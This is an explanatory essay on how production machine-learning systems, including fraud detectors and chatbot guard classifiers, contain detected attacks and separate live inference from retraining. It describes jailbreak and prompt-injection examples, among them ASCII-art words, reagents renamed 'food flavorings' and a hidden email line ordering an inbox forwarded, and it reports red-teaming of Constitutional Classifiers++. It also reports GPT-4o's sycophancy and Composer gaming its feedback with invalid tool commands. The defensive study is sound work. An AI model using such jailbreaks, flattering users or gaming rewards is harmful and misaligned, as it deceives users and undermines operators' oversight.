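# Separating Live Inference from On-Demand Retraining: How Production Machine Learning Systems Respond to Detected Attacks

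## Why live inference and retraining are kept apart

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. Banks use it to spot stolen cards, email providers to filter spam, websites to tell human visitors from automated ones (bots), and antivirus firms to recognise malicious programs. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use the same technique at a far larger scale. All of these systems have opponents who gain something when the software gets a case wrong. Once an opponent finds a weakness, the operator must keep the system answering every request within milliseconds or seconds while somebody finds out what happened and corrects the model, which can take hours or days. Many operators therefore use separate software for the two jobs.

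### Training, inference and the two paths

A model is a rule stored as a large set of numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers using examples. For a card-fraud model, each example is a past payment with features, which are measurable facts such as the amount, the country and the minutes since the card's last use, and a label, which is the right answer, either fraud or legitimate. The training program adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Inference means using the trained model on a new payment whose label nobody knows yet. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are trained mostly on plain text, where the next word serves as the label.

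The serving path is the software that handles each live request and must answer within a fixed time. The offline path is the slower inspection, labelling, retraining and testing done outside live requests. Logs and alerts go from the serving path to the offline path, and new model versions go back.

### Four kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, someone crafts an input that a trained model misjudges, without changing the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of ID.me, a face-recognition service that several state agencies used to check benefit claims. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Evasion seldom requires sophisticated techniques. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing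 detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 evasion attempts, in which attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images.

Poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from. For example, a spammer can send junk mail filled with words from ordinary emails. If the filter then trains on those messages as spam, it starts to block legitimate mail too. These are false positives, legitimate requests wrongly treated as attacks. Researchers demonstrated this attack on spam filters as early as 2008.

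The other two kinds concern language models. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets a model to give help it was trained or guarded to refuse. A user might draw a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and receive an answer that the same chatbot refuses when the word appears in plain letters. Prompt injection works through content that an AI agent reads on its user's behalf. Someone asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains a hidden line telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. (Vassilev and colleagues call this the indirect form, and use "prompt injection" more widely.)

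Evasion, jailbreaks and prompt injection reach a system through the serving path and leave the model unchanged, so retraining can be a remedy. But poisoning reaches the model through retraining, so an operator who responds to every suspicious event by training on fresh data may help a poisoner corrupt the model.

### Attack and ordinary drift

Data also change when nobody intends harm. Shoppers spend differently in December, and a new phone changes how web traffic looks. Any change over time in the data a model receives is called drift. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) lists three traits that distinguish adversarial drift: only the malicious examples change, the change depends on the particular model in use because the attacker has probed it first, and the attacker always intends the change to make that model fail.

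Many drift detectors look for any shift in the incoming data, so they raise false alarms over harmless changes. They are also designed on the assumption that drift is unrelated to the model in use, but an attacker who has studied the system can shape an attack to evade the detector too. Because the attack depends on the model, however, the designer has some influence over what future attacks will look like. Adversarial and natural drift often occur together, since busy shopping seasons attract thieves as well as customers, and an analyst looking at a bad week may not know at first which kind is to blame.

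### Reasons for the split

The most obvious reason is time. Software at Akamai, a company that shields websites from malicious traffic, has only milliseconds to assess a request, so Zilberberg (2026), in *Machine Learning Operations*, puts model evaluation, tuning and retraining outside the request path.

Training and inference also load hardware differently. Training pushes huge batches of data through a model and benefits from raw computing throughput, whereas inference has to respond quickly to a waiting user. Google's eighth generation of AI chips has a separate design for each. The TPU 8t, for training, links up to 9,600 chips into one unit, and the TPU 8i, for serving, has enough fast memory to keep a model's working data on the chip. But Vahdat notes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both chips can run various workloads, so the hardware argument for separating training from inference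 is about cost. It matters a great deal for a large language model and perhaps not at all for a small fraud model that trains and runs on the same ordinary servers.

A more important reason is that a retrained model may be worse than the one it replaces. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The fault, which OpenAI missed before launch, did not result from an attack. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the changes weakened the influence of the main signal, as OpenAI explained in a post quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and gave users an earlier version, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The repair was quick because OpenAI still had a last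 known good version, the most recent one known to have worked in production.

Even a better model can break the software around it. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, studied deployed systems with millions of users and found code that relied on a model's outputs following a particular distribution. Engineers had to run the old and new versions side by side until the new one had processed enough data, so known weaknesses often stayed open for a long time. Keeping retraining separate from live inference, with the tests and handovers involved, therefore slows fixes.

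Keeping retraining separate from live inference makes it harder for strangers to change a model's parameters. Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up new language from the people who talked to it on Twitter and other services. CNN (2016) reported that Tay was posting praise of Hitler less than a day after its launch in March 2016. Tay is weaker evidence for the separation than its fame suggests, because users could also tell it to "repeat after me" and it would repost whatever they said, which involves no learning.

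### Continuous, scheduled and on-demand retraining

Operators differ in how often they let new data change the model, and in what triggers the change. At one extreme, the model learns continuously from live data. The case for this is strong in recommendation, where a user's interests can shift within minutes. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) argued that standard tools separated training from serving so completely that a model could not react to its users in real time. They described the system that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built instead.

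Monolith records what users do, such as clicking or liking, in one queue and the features of each request in another. A program matches the two by a key unique to the request to produce labelled training examples. The match can take days, since a user may buy an item well after seeing it. A training cluster consumes the examples as they arrive and updates its own copy of the parameters. Every minute or so, it sends the serving machines the parameters for individual users and items that have changed since the last transfer. Monolith copies the weights that all users share once a day, when traffic is low. Even here, training and serving run on separate machines with separate copies of the model, but changes to the user and item parameters reach the serving machines within minutes, without the inspection that would normally come first.

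Online training improved predictions in tests by Liu and colleagues. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked advertisement above a randomly chosen unclicked one, where guessing scores 50 percent. On a public advertising dataset, the gains were small. A model updated every five hours scored 79.66 percent, against 79.42 for one that got no updates, and a model updated every half hour scored 79.80, against 79.43. In a seven-day live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved daily AUC by 14 to 18 percent.

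None of these tests involved users who were trying to mislead the model. A continuously learning model can adapt to a new fraud pattern before any analyst notices it if correct labels arrive quickly, but when the attacker's own behaviour supplies the labels, what the model wrongly learns affects other users within minutes. Recovery is also harder. Monolith saved a full snapshot only once a day, which Liu and colleagues calculated was safe against server failures. With 1,000 servers and 15 million daily users, roughly one failure every ten days would lose a day's feedback from 15,000 people. That calculation does not apply to poisoning, where the operator would have to identify the last clean snapshot and discard everything the model had learned since then, for every user.

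More recent systems still retrain quickly, but they again test each new version before release. Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, trains its coding model Composer on the reactions of live users and can release a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, says each candidate must pass a set of evaluations before it goes live. Despite these evaluations, Composer learned to issue invalid tool commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor at first discarded examples containing such commands and so never penalized them. No outsider was involved, but an attacker who understood the feedback signal could presumably exploit similar gaps.

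Under scheduled retraining, the more conservative approach, the operator trains, tests and releases a new version every night, week or month. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reported that most other providers of language models trained on fixed datasets or used paid labellers, and released a new model every few months, while Cursor's autocomplete model went through a cycle in under two hours. A schedule leaves time for testing, ties each version to a known set of data, and helps the model keep up with gradual drift without anyone having to raise an alarm. Its main weakness under attack is delay. If an attack begins at a random moment and the operator retrains every T days, the next run is T/2 days away on average and T days at worst. With weekly retraining, work on a correction starts three and a half days after the attack begins, on average, and the run will help only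 if the data already contain correctly labelled examples of the attack. An attacker who poisons the training data can also rely on the next run taking place.

On-demand retraining starts when something has gone wrong. An alert signals that an attack may be under way, but retraining begins only when a rule or a human decision triggers it. At Akamai, it can be either. This lets the operator start promptly and choose data with the attack in mind. However, an attack that raises no alert gets no correction. The data may also consist of only a few examples, and the people involved are in a hurry. An attacker might provoke false alerts to waste their time or to get chosen examples into the training set.

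Operators may have good reason not to retrain at all, at least at first. Evtimov and colleagues found it more scalable to leave the main model alone and surround it with defence algorithms, which engineers can patch quickly when a new attack appears. For language models, that role often falls to a guard classifier, a separate model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Attackers can evade the guard classifier too, and engineers must sometimes retrain it, but it is smaller than the main model and fewer systems depend on it. For an operator with active opponents, a sensible arrangement is probably to retrain on a regular schedule for drift and on demand for attacks, with quick patches around the model in the meantime.

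### Prevention, repair and the exposure window

When spam defenders only reacted to attacks, each new attack succeeded for a while before they countered it. Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns* how spammers first misspelled telltale words and added innocent ones to get past text filters, then in 2005 began putting the message inside an image. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that reads text from pictures. Spammers then covered the images in random noise, and defenders moved on to models that classified images by their visual features. Biggio and Roli call this pattern reactive security and recommend a proactive approach, in which designers simulate likely attacks and build defences before the system goes live.

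*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) contrasts proactive and reactive security in terms of two delays. δP is the time and effort an attacker needs to degrade the model, and δR is the time the defender needs to notice the damage and repair the model by retraining. Proactive security is meant to lengthen δP, as thicker vault walls do in a museum, while reactive security is meant to shorten δR, as cameras and alarms do.

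In a crude approximation, the attacker takes δP to find a working attack, the defender then takes δR to repair the model, and the attacker starts over. The system is exposed for δR / (δP + δR) of the time. If δP is ten days and δR is two, that share is one-sixth. Either doubling δP or halving δR lowers it to one-eleventh. A real attacker may prepare the next attack while the current one still works, which would increase the share.

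However, Sethi and colleagues argue that the two delays are linked. A very strict model, which accepts only a narrow range of inputs as legitimate, is hard to evade. But an attacker who does get through must have imitated legitimate users closely, so the attack is harder to detect and harder to separate from honest traffic for retraining. A longer δP can therefore lead to a longer δR. They propose hiding from attackers which features matter most, so that the defender can still detect an attack and recover. This conflicts somewhat with an old security principle they also cite, that a defender should assume the attacker knows the system.

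For a production system it helps to break the repair time into parts. The exposure window is the time from an attack's first success until the correction protects all traffic:

exposure window = detection + triage + building + testing + release

Detection ends with an alert. Triage ends with a decision, made by a person or by applying a rule, that the attack is real and retraining is worthwhile. Building covers collecting and labelling examples as well as the training run. Testing checks the new model, and release lasts until that model handles every request. Where steps overlap, each term counts only the time that its step adds. Because the window is the sum of these terms, if fraud goes unnoticed for three weeks, cutting the training run from six hours to one barely shortens it. Containment, a temporary measure that limits an attack before a corrected model exists, can reduce the harm done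 during the window but does not close it.

### One fraud attempt from start to finish

Suppose a thief with stolen card numbers discovers that a bank's fraud model lets small gift-card purchases through. The thief makes the first purchase at nine on Monday morning. The serving path computes its features, the model gives it a low fraud score, and the bank approves it in a fraction of a second and logs the details. More purchases follow, and by nine on Wednesday enough cardholders have disputed charges for a monitoring program to raise an alert. An analyst finds a common pattern in the logged payments and confirms an attack by noon. To contain it, the bank starts asking for a one-time code on small gift-card purchases, which annoys honest customers. The analyst also triggers a retraining run. Overnight, the offline path labels the disputed payments, adds them to older data and trains a new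 model, which is ready at nine on Thursday. Engineers spend the day checking that the new model catches fraudulent payments held back from training and doesn't reject more honest buyers than before. At five they begin a staged rollout, giving the new model a small share of traffic and increasing it only while the measurements stay acceptable. They keep the old model as the last known good version. At noon on Friday the new model takes over all payments, and the bank drops the one-time code. The exposure window was 99 hours: 48 for detection, 3 for triage, 21 for building, 8 for testing and 19 for release.

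## What the serving path can do by itself

For the first two days of the gift-card fraud, the bank had only its serving path to stop the thief. For the next two, it relied on a one-time code added to that path. Until a corrected model arrives, the damage an attack does depends on what the live software can check within its time limit and how fast the operator can change the software's settings.

### From request to action

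Almeida describes the usual sequence on the engineering blog of the digital bank Nubank. A customer does something in an app, such as applying for a loan, and the software turns data about that event into features. Some features come straight from the request, while others, such as the number of payments on a card in the past hour, need a lookup in stored records. The model computes a score from the features, and a separate program, the decision layer, compares the score with one or more thresholds and picks an action.

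Radar, the fraud system at the payments company Stripe, evaluates more than 1,000 characteristics of each payment in less than 100 milliseconds, according to Stripe's *How we built it*. It gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 99. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* explains that Radar blocks payments that score 75 or more by default and allows the rest. Merchants can add milder actions, such as requiring extra authentication from the cardholder or having a person review payments that score from 65 to 74 after the card network has approved them. Both options add a slower, better check without making every customer wait.

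A limit of 100 milliseconds rules out any check that depends on a human reader or a cardholder's later complaint, as well as most language models. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports timings from a security-monitoring system in which simple detectors needed 11 microseconds per event. The faster of two language models needed 0.9 seconds per call, nine times Stripe's limit, and the slower one needed 6.1 seconds. A chatbot has more time for checks because its users already wait seconds for an answer. A guard classifier can also run while the main model is still writing and stop it partway. The operator needs to decide in advance whether a request goes through if a check doesn't finish in time.

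A fast decision also can't use records that arrive late. When the same researchers simulated delivery delays and the loss of 2 percent of events in transit, one detection method caught 57.9 percent of attacks, down from 62.3 percent.

### Cascades

An operator can afford a slow check on live traffic if only a few requests need it. In a cascade, a cheap check examines every request and passes the suspicious ones to a costlier check. Suppose the first check costs c1 per request, the second costs c2, and the first escalates a share p of the traffic. Out of N requests, all N incur c1 and pN of them also incur c2, for a total of N·c1 + pN·c2. Dividing by N gives

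average cost per request = c1 + p·c2

This is cheaper than running the costly check on everything as long as c1 is less than (1 − p)·c2.

The savings can be large. In the security-monitoring test, detectors reduced 422,509 events a day to 4,732 signals, other software combined related signals into alerts, and 85 of these alerts went to a language model, so p was about 0.02 percent. The more expensive of the two models tested cost $0.76 a day. Sending it every event at the same price per call would have cost about $3,800 a day.

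The average doesn't show some problems. An escalated request has to wait for both checks. An attacker who sends a flood of borderline requests can raise p, which increases the operator's bill. An attack that gets past the first check never reaches the second. If the first check escalates 95 percent of attacks and the second recognises 90 percent of those, the cascade stops 85.5 percent of attacks. Improving the second check cannot raise that figure above 95 percent.

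*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested a two-model cascade on prompt injections hidden in legal contracts. A mid-sized model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened every contract, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 examined those that Haiku flagged. The cascade cost 6.5 times less than using Opus on every contract and eliminated false positives. It caught 90 percent of the attacks, the same share as Haiku alone, and could not have caught more because Opus never saw the contracts that Haiku passed. Making Haiku's own threshold stricter instead saved only 0.02 cents per contract and lowered the share caught to 84.4 percent.

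A first check can also decide the clear cases by itself, whether harmless or harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores prompts for possible hacking with a probe, a tiny classifier that takes as input the internal numbers a language model already computes. The system passed prompts that scored below a lower threshold, flagged those above an upper one, and sent only the rest to a full language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This cascade escalated fewer than one prompt in ten and had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. (The saving can exceed what p suggests if the escalated prompts are short, because c2 is the average cost of those prompts only.) Disguised attacks were still hard to detect. When another model rewrote harmful requests as stories,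 the probe alone missed 42 percent of them and Flash missed 21 percent.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually full figures for a cascade of this kind. Its Constitutional Classifiers guard against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates training examples for them from a written set of rules, called the constitution. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent but added 23.7 percent to computing costs.

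It also judged prompts and answers separately, which attackers learned to exploit. For example, they told Claude to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings" so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first replaced the two classifiers with one, called an exchange classifier, that reads the answer together with the question. The new classifier was more robust but used 50 percent more compute than the system it replaced.

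They then built a cascade whose first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10 percent of traffic. With c2 set to 1, the formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77 percent of that, the same share Cunningham and colleagues report. Further reductions in compute therefore had to come mainly from a first stage that used less of it.

The final system uses a probe for that stage. As Claude produces each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes many intermediate values called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harmfulness score. A running average smooths the score so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. The probe adds negligible computation because the activations already exist. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion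 parameters needs 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

If the smoothed score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Higher scores mean harm is more likely. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −3, the weighted sum is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the classifier narrowly outweighs the probe. Including the probe's score helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On a set of jailbreak attempts, their rankings agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers did.

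The paper compares four systems. Its robustness figures come from red-teaming, in which Anthropic offered outsiders up to $35,000 for breaking the safeguards. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that, on more than five of eight forbidden questions, gets an answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Added computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Live traffic refused |
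|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| First two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the last generation and 8-fold relative to the first cascade. With a probe that uses almost no compute and 5.5 percent of traffic escalated, the formula gives a drop from 0.43 to about 0.055, which accounts for the 8-fold reduction. Cascading accounts for only part of the 40-fold reduction, because an updated second-stage model had already cut compute threefold. The final system adds about 1 percent to the compute needed to run Claude Opus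 4.0.

The improvement in refusal rate also depends on the baseline. For a month from 1 December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode, scoring real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on the scores. It flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal, or about one in 110 of those that the probe escalated. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38 percent that Anthropic reported for the first generation in 2025. But their own version of that system refused only 0.073 percent, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

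In an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, participants found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in comparable detail. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but it only weakly supports the claim that the system is harder to break than the first cascade. At the first cascade's rate, participants would have found an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, so finding only one could easily be luck. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that ordinary software bugs around a classifier can work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier is.

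### Setting a threshold

All of these systems must balance missing attacks against blocking legitimate users. Kramár and colleagues weighted these errors explicitly when choosing a threshold: 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless questions about security. In effect, they accepted some missed attacks and some false positives on security questions to keep false positives on ordinary traffic rare.

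Suppose a payments company handles a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, roughly the rate that Stripe reports. With the threshold at 75, it stops 700 frauds and wrongly blocks 999 honest payments, or 0.1 percent, which is also Stripe's figure. If it lowered the threshold to 65, it would stop 850 frauds and block 4,995 honest payments, or 0.5 percent. That is 150 more frauds stopped and 3,996 more honest payments blocked, about 27 for each additional fraud. If a fraud costs $80 and a wrongly blocked sale costs $5, the change would save the company $12,000 a day but cost it about $20,000, so it should keep the threshold at 75.

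Then an attacker finds a trick that adds 2,000 fraudulent payments a day, all scoring between 65 and 74. Lowering the threshold now stops 2,150 more frauds and saves $172,000, at the same $20,000 cost. The lower threshold remains worthwhile until a corrected model scores those payments above 75, after which it loses the company money again. If the attacker's payments score 20, moving the threshold to 65 doesn't stop them. The gift-card thief's purchases had low scores, so the bank needed a different measure.

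For language models, a strict threshold can also limit the harm from a successful jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless and calls this zone the safety margin. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the boundary, so the attacker may obtain nothing dangerous.

### Containment without retraining

A stricter threshold is one of seven common containment measures. The times below are rough estimates for controls the operator has already built.

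| Measure | Time to take effect | What it stops | Whom it harms | When it should expire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an account | Seconds to minutes | Further attempts from that account | Innocent people misidentified as attackers, or sharing the account | After a successful appeal; never for proven attackers |
| Rate limit | Seconds to minutes | Trial and error, and attacks that need volume | Heavy legitimate users | When traffic returns to normal; a loose limit can stay |
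| Hand-written rule | Minutes to hours to write, seconds to spread | The pattern it describes | Legitimate users who match the pattern | When a corrected model catches the pattern |
| Stricter threshold | Seconds to minutes | Attacks that score just below the old threshold | Legitimate users with borderline scores | When a corrected model handles all traffic |
| Routing to a less capable model | Seconds to minutes | Misuse that needs the stronger model | Legitimate users with similar requests, who get weaker answers | When the guard can tell the two groups apart |
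| Restoring an older model | Minutes if it is still loaded, otherwise hours | Faults and poisoning introduced since that version | Everyone who relied on later improvements | When a corrected version passes its tests |
| Switching off a product feature | Seconds to minutes | Every attack that uses the feature | Everyone who uses it | As soon as a narrower measure works |

Most of these responses are quick because they change a setting, not the program. Almeida recommends feature flags, which are switches stored outside the program that the live software checks as it runs. An engineer can flip one without waiting for a new software release, which takes time and may fail. A flag might tighten a threshold, close a loan application form, or switch to a simpler fallback model that doesn't use the input attackers are manipulating. It might also replace that input with a neutral value that, on average,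 barely changes the score.

Fast changes carry their own risks, so emergency controls need testing before an emergency. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, can get a new security rule to 90 percent of its servers within seconds, according to its *Code Orange* (2025). On 5 December 2025, its engineers were gradually releasing a protection against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so they turned the tool off through the fast global system. According to Cloudflare (2025), the off switch had worked in earlier incidents, but nobody had used it on that type of rule, and it exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. As a result, websites accounting for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

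Blocking accounts is precise if the operator knows who is behind a request. OpenAI can temporarily revoke a customer's access to certain models when its suspicious cybersecurity traffic passes set thresholds. But that customer may be a company with thousands of users, and unless each request identifies the individual, one attacker can get all of them cut off. Stripe blocks narrower targets. When a merchant refunds a payment as fraudulent, Stripe adds the card and email address to that merchant's block list, though a thief with many stolen cards can switch to another.

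Rate limits work because attackers learn by trial and error. If finding a weakness takes 1,000 attempts and each account gets ten a day, an attacker needs 100 days with one account, but only one day with 100 accounts. Almeida also suggests delaying answers so that attackers can't easily connect a change they made with its result. A bank could hold back a mortgage decision for some hours after the model has made it, though honest applicants would have to wait too. Hand-written rules are the most precise measure and often the first that engineers try, but they accumulate and become brittle as attackers find ways around each one.

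Routing a request to a weaker model is a milder response than refusing it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes sending suspicious security requests to the older GPT-5.2 and acknowledges that legitimate work may trigger the switch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) similarly reports that Claude Fable 5 passed almost all biology questions to a weaker model at launch. Restoring an older model worked for OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update because the update itself caused the problem, but an evasion attack that exploits a weakness shared by both versions will work just as well on the old one.

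### The case for remedies outside the model

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, AI, Ethics, and Society conference proceedings, 2025) argues that operators should rely on measures like these far more often, and that most companies don't need robust models, which are trained to withstand crafted inputs. Such training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training, and the resulting models are usually less accurate on ordinary data.

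Their argument rests on a break-even formula. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, p the share of requests that are attacks (not the escalated share, as above), and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the normal model and that the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on anything else. If all errors cost the same, and leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

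z = A·p

If the original model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of inputs are attacks, z is 0.95 percentage points, so a robust model must be at least 94.05 percent accurate to be worth using. Most robust models lose more than 0.95 points of accuracy.

But the result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. If an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the same equation gives z = kAp / (1 − p + kp). For k = 10, the operator could give up 8.7 points of accuracy and still break even. For k = 100, it could give up 48 points, and almost any robust model would be worth using. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudulent borrower moves the money abroad. They also recommend auditing a random sample of predictions to estimate p, which most companies can only guess at.

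Raff and colleagues' case studies are more persuasive than their formula. In one, criminals in China took $77 million from a government tax office by animating stolen photographs to fool its face-recognition check. The researchers would have had people register in person and receive a cryptographic key, which no deepfake can imitate. In other cases, the attack needed conditions that a real attacker would rarely have, or an easier method would have achieved the same result. However, there are only eight cases, and the researchers relied on their own judgement to rate how realistic each type of attack is.

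The antivirus product Cylance was the exception among the eight. Attackers could evade it by adding text from its list of trusted programs to malicious files. Because it ran on customers' own computers, anyone could take it apart and study it, and Raff and colleagues concluded that a robust model was one of the few workable remedies. They also make exceptions for banks, governments and companies that supply models to others. These exceptions cover much of fraud and malware detection, where attackers are most persistent.

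Public chatbots fall in between. Checking identity helps, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a pilot that gives vetted security professionals fuller access, so a strict threshold for other users does less harm. But a chatbot has to accept almost any text from almost anyone, and no fixed rule can separate every harmful request from the harmless ones, so the operator still needs a guard classifier that learns from examples.

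Raff and colleagues still recommend retraining regularly, since changing the model every quarter shortens the useful life of any attack built against the previous version. Almeida, who works at a bank, goes further and calls frequent retraining the only sustainable defence at scale, with quick controls to prevent disasters in the meantime. This seems right for a bank, which can't stop scoring payments the way a tax office can stop relying on face recognition.

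## The data that must pass between the two paths

The bank's analyst recognised the gift-card fraud because the serving path had logged each payment. Retraining needs a fuller log. For a payment made on Monday morning, engineers need the data the model had at that moment and the outcome of the payment, which the bank discovered only later. The retraining path then sends the corrected model to the serving path, with everything the live software needs to run it properly.

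### One decision on record

The record below covers the thief's first purchase. When the serving path makes the decision, it fills in every field except the last two. A separate program adds the outcome later, using the request identifier to find the right payment.

| Field | Sample value | Question it helps answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | pay-58213 | Which dispute or review belongs to this payment? |
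| Time of request | Monday, 09:00:00.412 | What had already happened by then? |
| Raw input | Reference to encrypted payment details | What would a newly invented feature have shown? |
| Feature values as used | $25; gift card; no other payments on the card in the past hour | What information did the model have? |
| Newest stored event included | Monday, 08:59:57 | Were any of the values out of date? |
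| Model version | fraud-41 | Which model made the mistake? |
| Configuration version | Rules 212, feature code 9c1e | Had somebody changed a rule or a feature? |
| Score and threshold | 12; block at 75 | Would a stricter threshold have helped? |
| Normal action and action taken | Approve; approve | Did a random test or a person override the model? |
| Chance of being allowed | 100% | How many similar payments does this one represent? |
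| Outcome | Fraud, from a cardholder's dispute | Was the decision right, and who judged it? |
| Time the outcome became known | Wednesday, 08:10 | Which training runs could have used it? |

For a chatbot, the raw input is the conversation, the score comes from the guard classifier, and the outcome is usually a reviewer's judgement.

A fraud system needs little space to store the feature values. If a payment has 1,000 features and each takes eight bytes, a million payments a day add about eight gigabytes before compression. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes a money-laundering detector, tested on 1.56 million simulated payments, that also logs how long each step took and what explanation it gave for an alert. Each log entry contains a fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, the fingerprint in the next one no longer matches. This makes it harder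 for an intruder to hide an attack, provided the operator keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere else.

### What the offline path sends back

The serving path cannot use a retrained model correctly without a list of its features, in the right order and with the right definitions. Databricks, a data software company, lets engineers save this information with the model as a package. The package also needs thresholds and rules, because a score of 75 from the new model may not mean the same thing as a 75 from the old one. A version number lets engineers trace later decisions to the package. The feature list can itself cause failures, as in November 2025, when an oversized feature file caused a large outage at Cloudflare.

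The last item is a record of the tests the model passed, and it should describe the exact file that will go live. Abolfadl converted a model to ONNX, a format that lets different programs run the same model, and compared the two versions on 303,129 payments. The average score changed by less than one ten-millionth, too little to reveal that the number of alerts had risen by 12 percent, from 6,458 to 7,232. The converted version rounded its sums more coarsely, which pushed more payments over the very low alert threshold of 0.000398.

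*Shooting the moving target* (Arun and Arnaldo, 2019) describes a platform from the security company PatternEx that passed data in both directions. The platform kept "golden datasets", each with examples of one kind of attack and a representative sample of harmless activity. When a customer's analyst contributed a new example, the platform added it to the right dataset, computed its features, retrained the affected models and put them in a central repository. More than 30 production environments, all using the same feature code, collected new models from there. The platform had 27 datasets and 70 models, and updated each model weekly.

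Separate datasets let engineers correct one detector without disturbing the others, and they keep a rare attack from getting lost among common ones. But someone has to decide which dataset each example belongs in, and a new kind of attack has no dataset yet. Automatic retraining can also train a model on a false example unless someone quarantines new data first. Arun and Arnaldo reported more than 1,000 successful deployments but no detection rates, so their paper is evidence that the arrangement is practical but little evidence of how many attacks it catches.

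### Logging without delaying the decision

If payment software had to wait for a database to confirm each log entry, a slow disk would delay customers and a broken database would stop payments. Operators avoid this with a queue, a holding area where the live software puts each entry before continuing its work. Another program stores the entry later.

*Analytics Ingestion Service* (Lacriola, 2025) describes a queue of this kind at Sysdig, a security company with a model that looks for hidden cryptocurrency mining. The detector replaces customer identifiers and other sensitive details with hashes, scrambled codes that nobody can directly reverse, and publishes each result to the queue. A second program checks the format and sorts the messages. A third collects them into batches and writes each batch to storage when it is full or a timer runs out. If storage fails for an hour, detection can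 continue while messages wait in the queue. Similarly, serving machines that fetch models from a repository can keep running the current model while the repository is down.

But a queue has limited room. Once it is full, the live software must wait or discard records, and a payment system should normally discard them. A crash can also destroy records still in memory. These losses aren't random, because queues tend to overflow when traffic is heaviest, and an attack may be causing that traffic. A separate running count of decisions at least lets engineers see how many records are missing and from what period. Records can also be lost when their format changes. Sysdig's sorting program skips messages that don't fit the agreed format, so a careless update to a detector could leave the new version with no usable records. The program does log each skipped message, so engineers can notice the problem.

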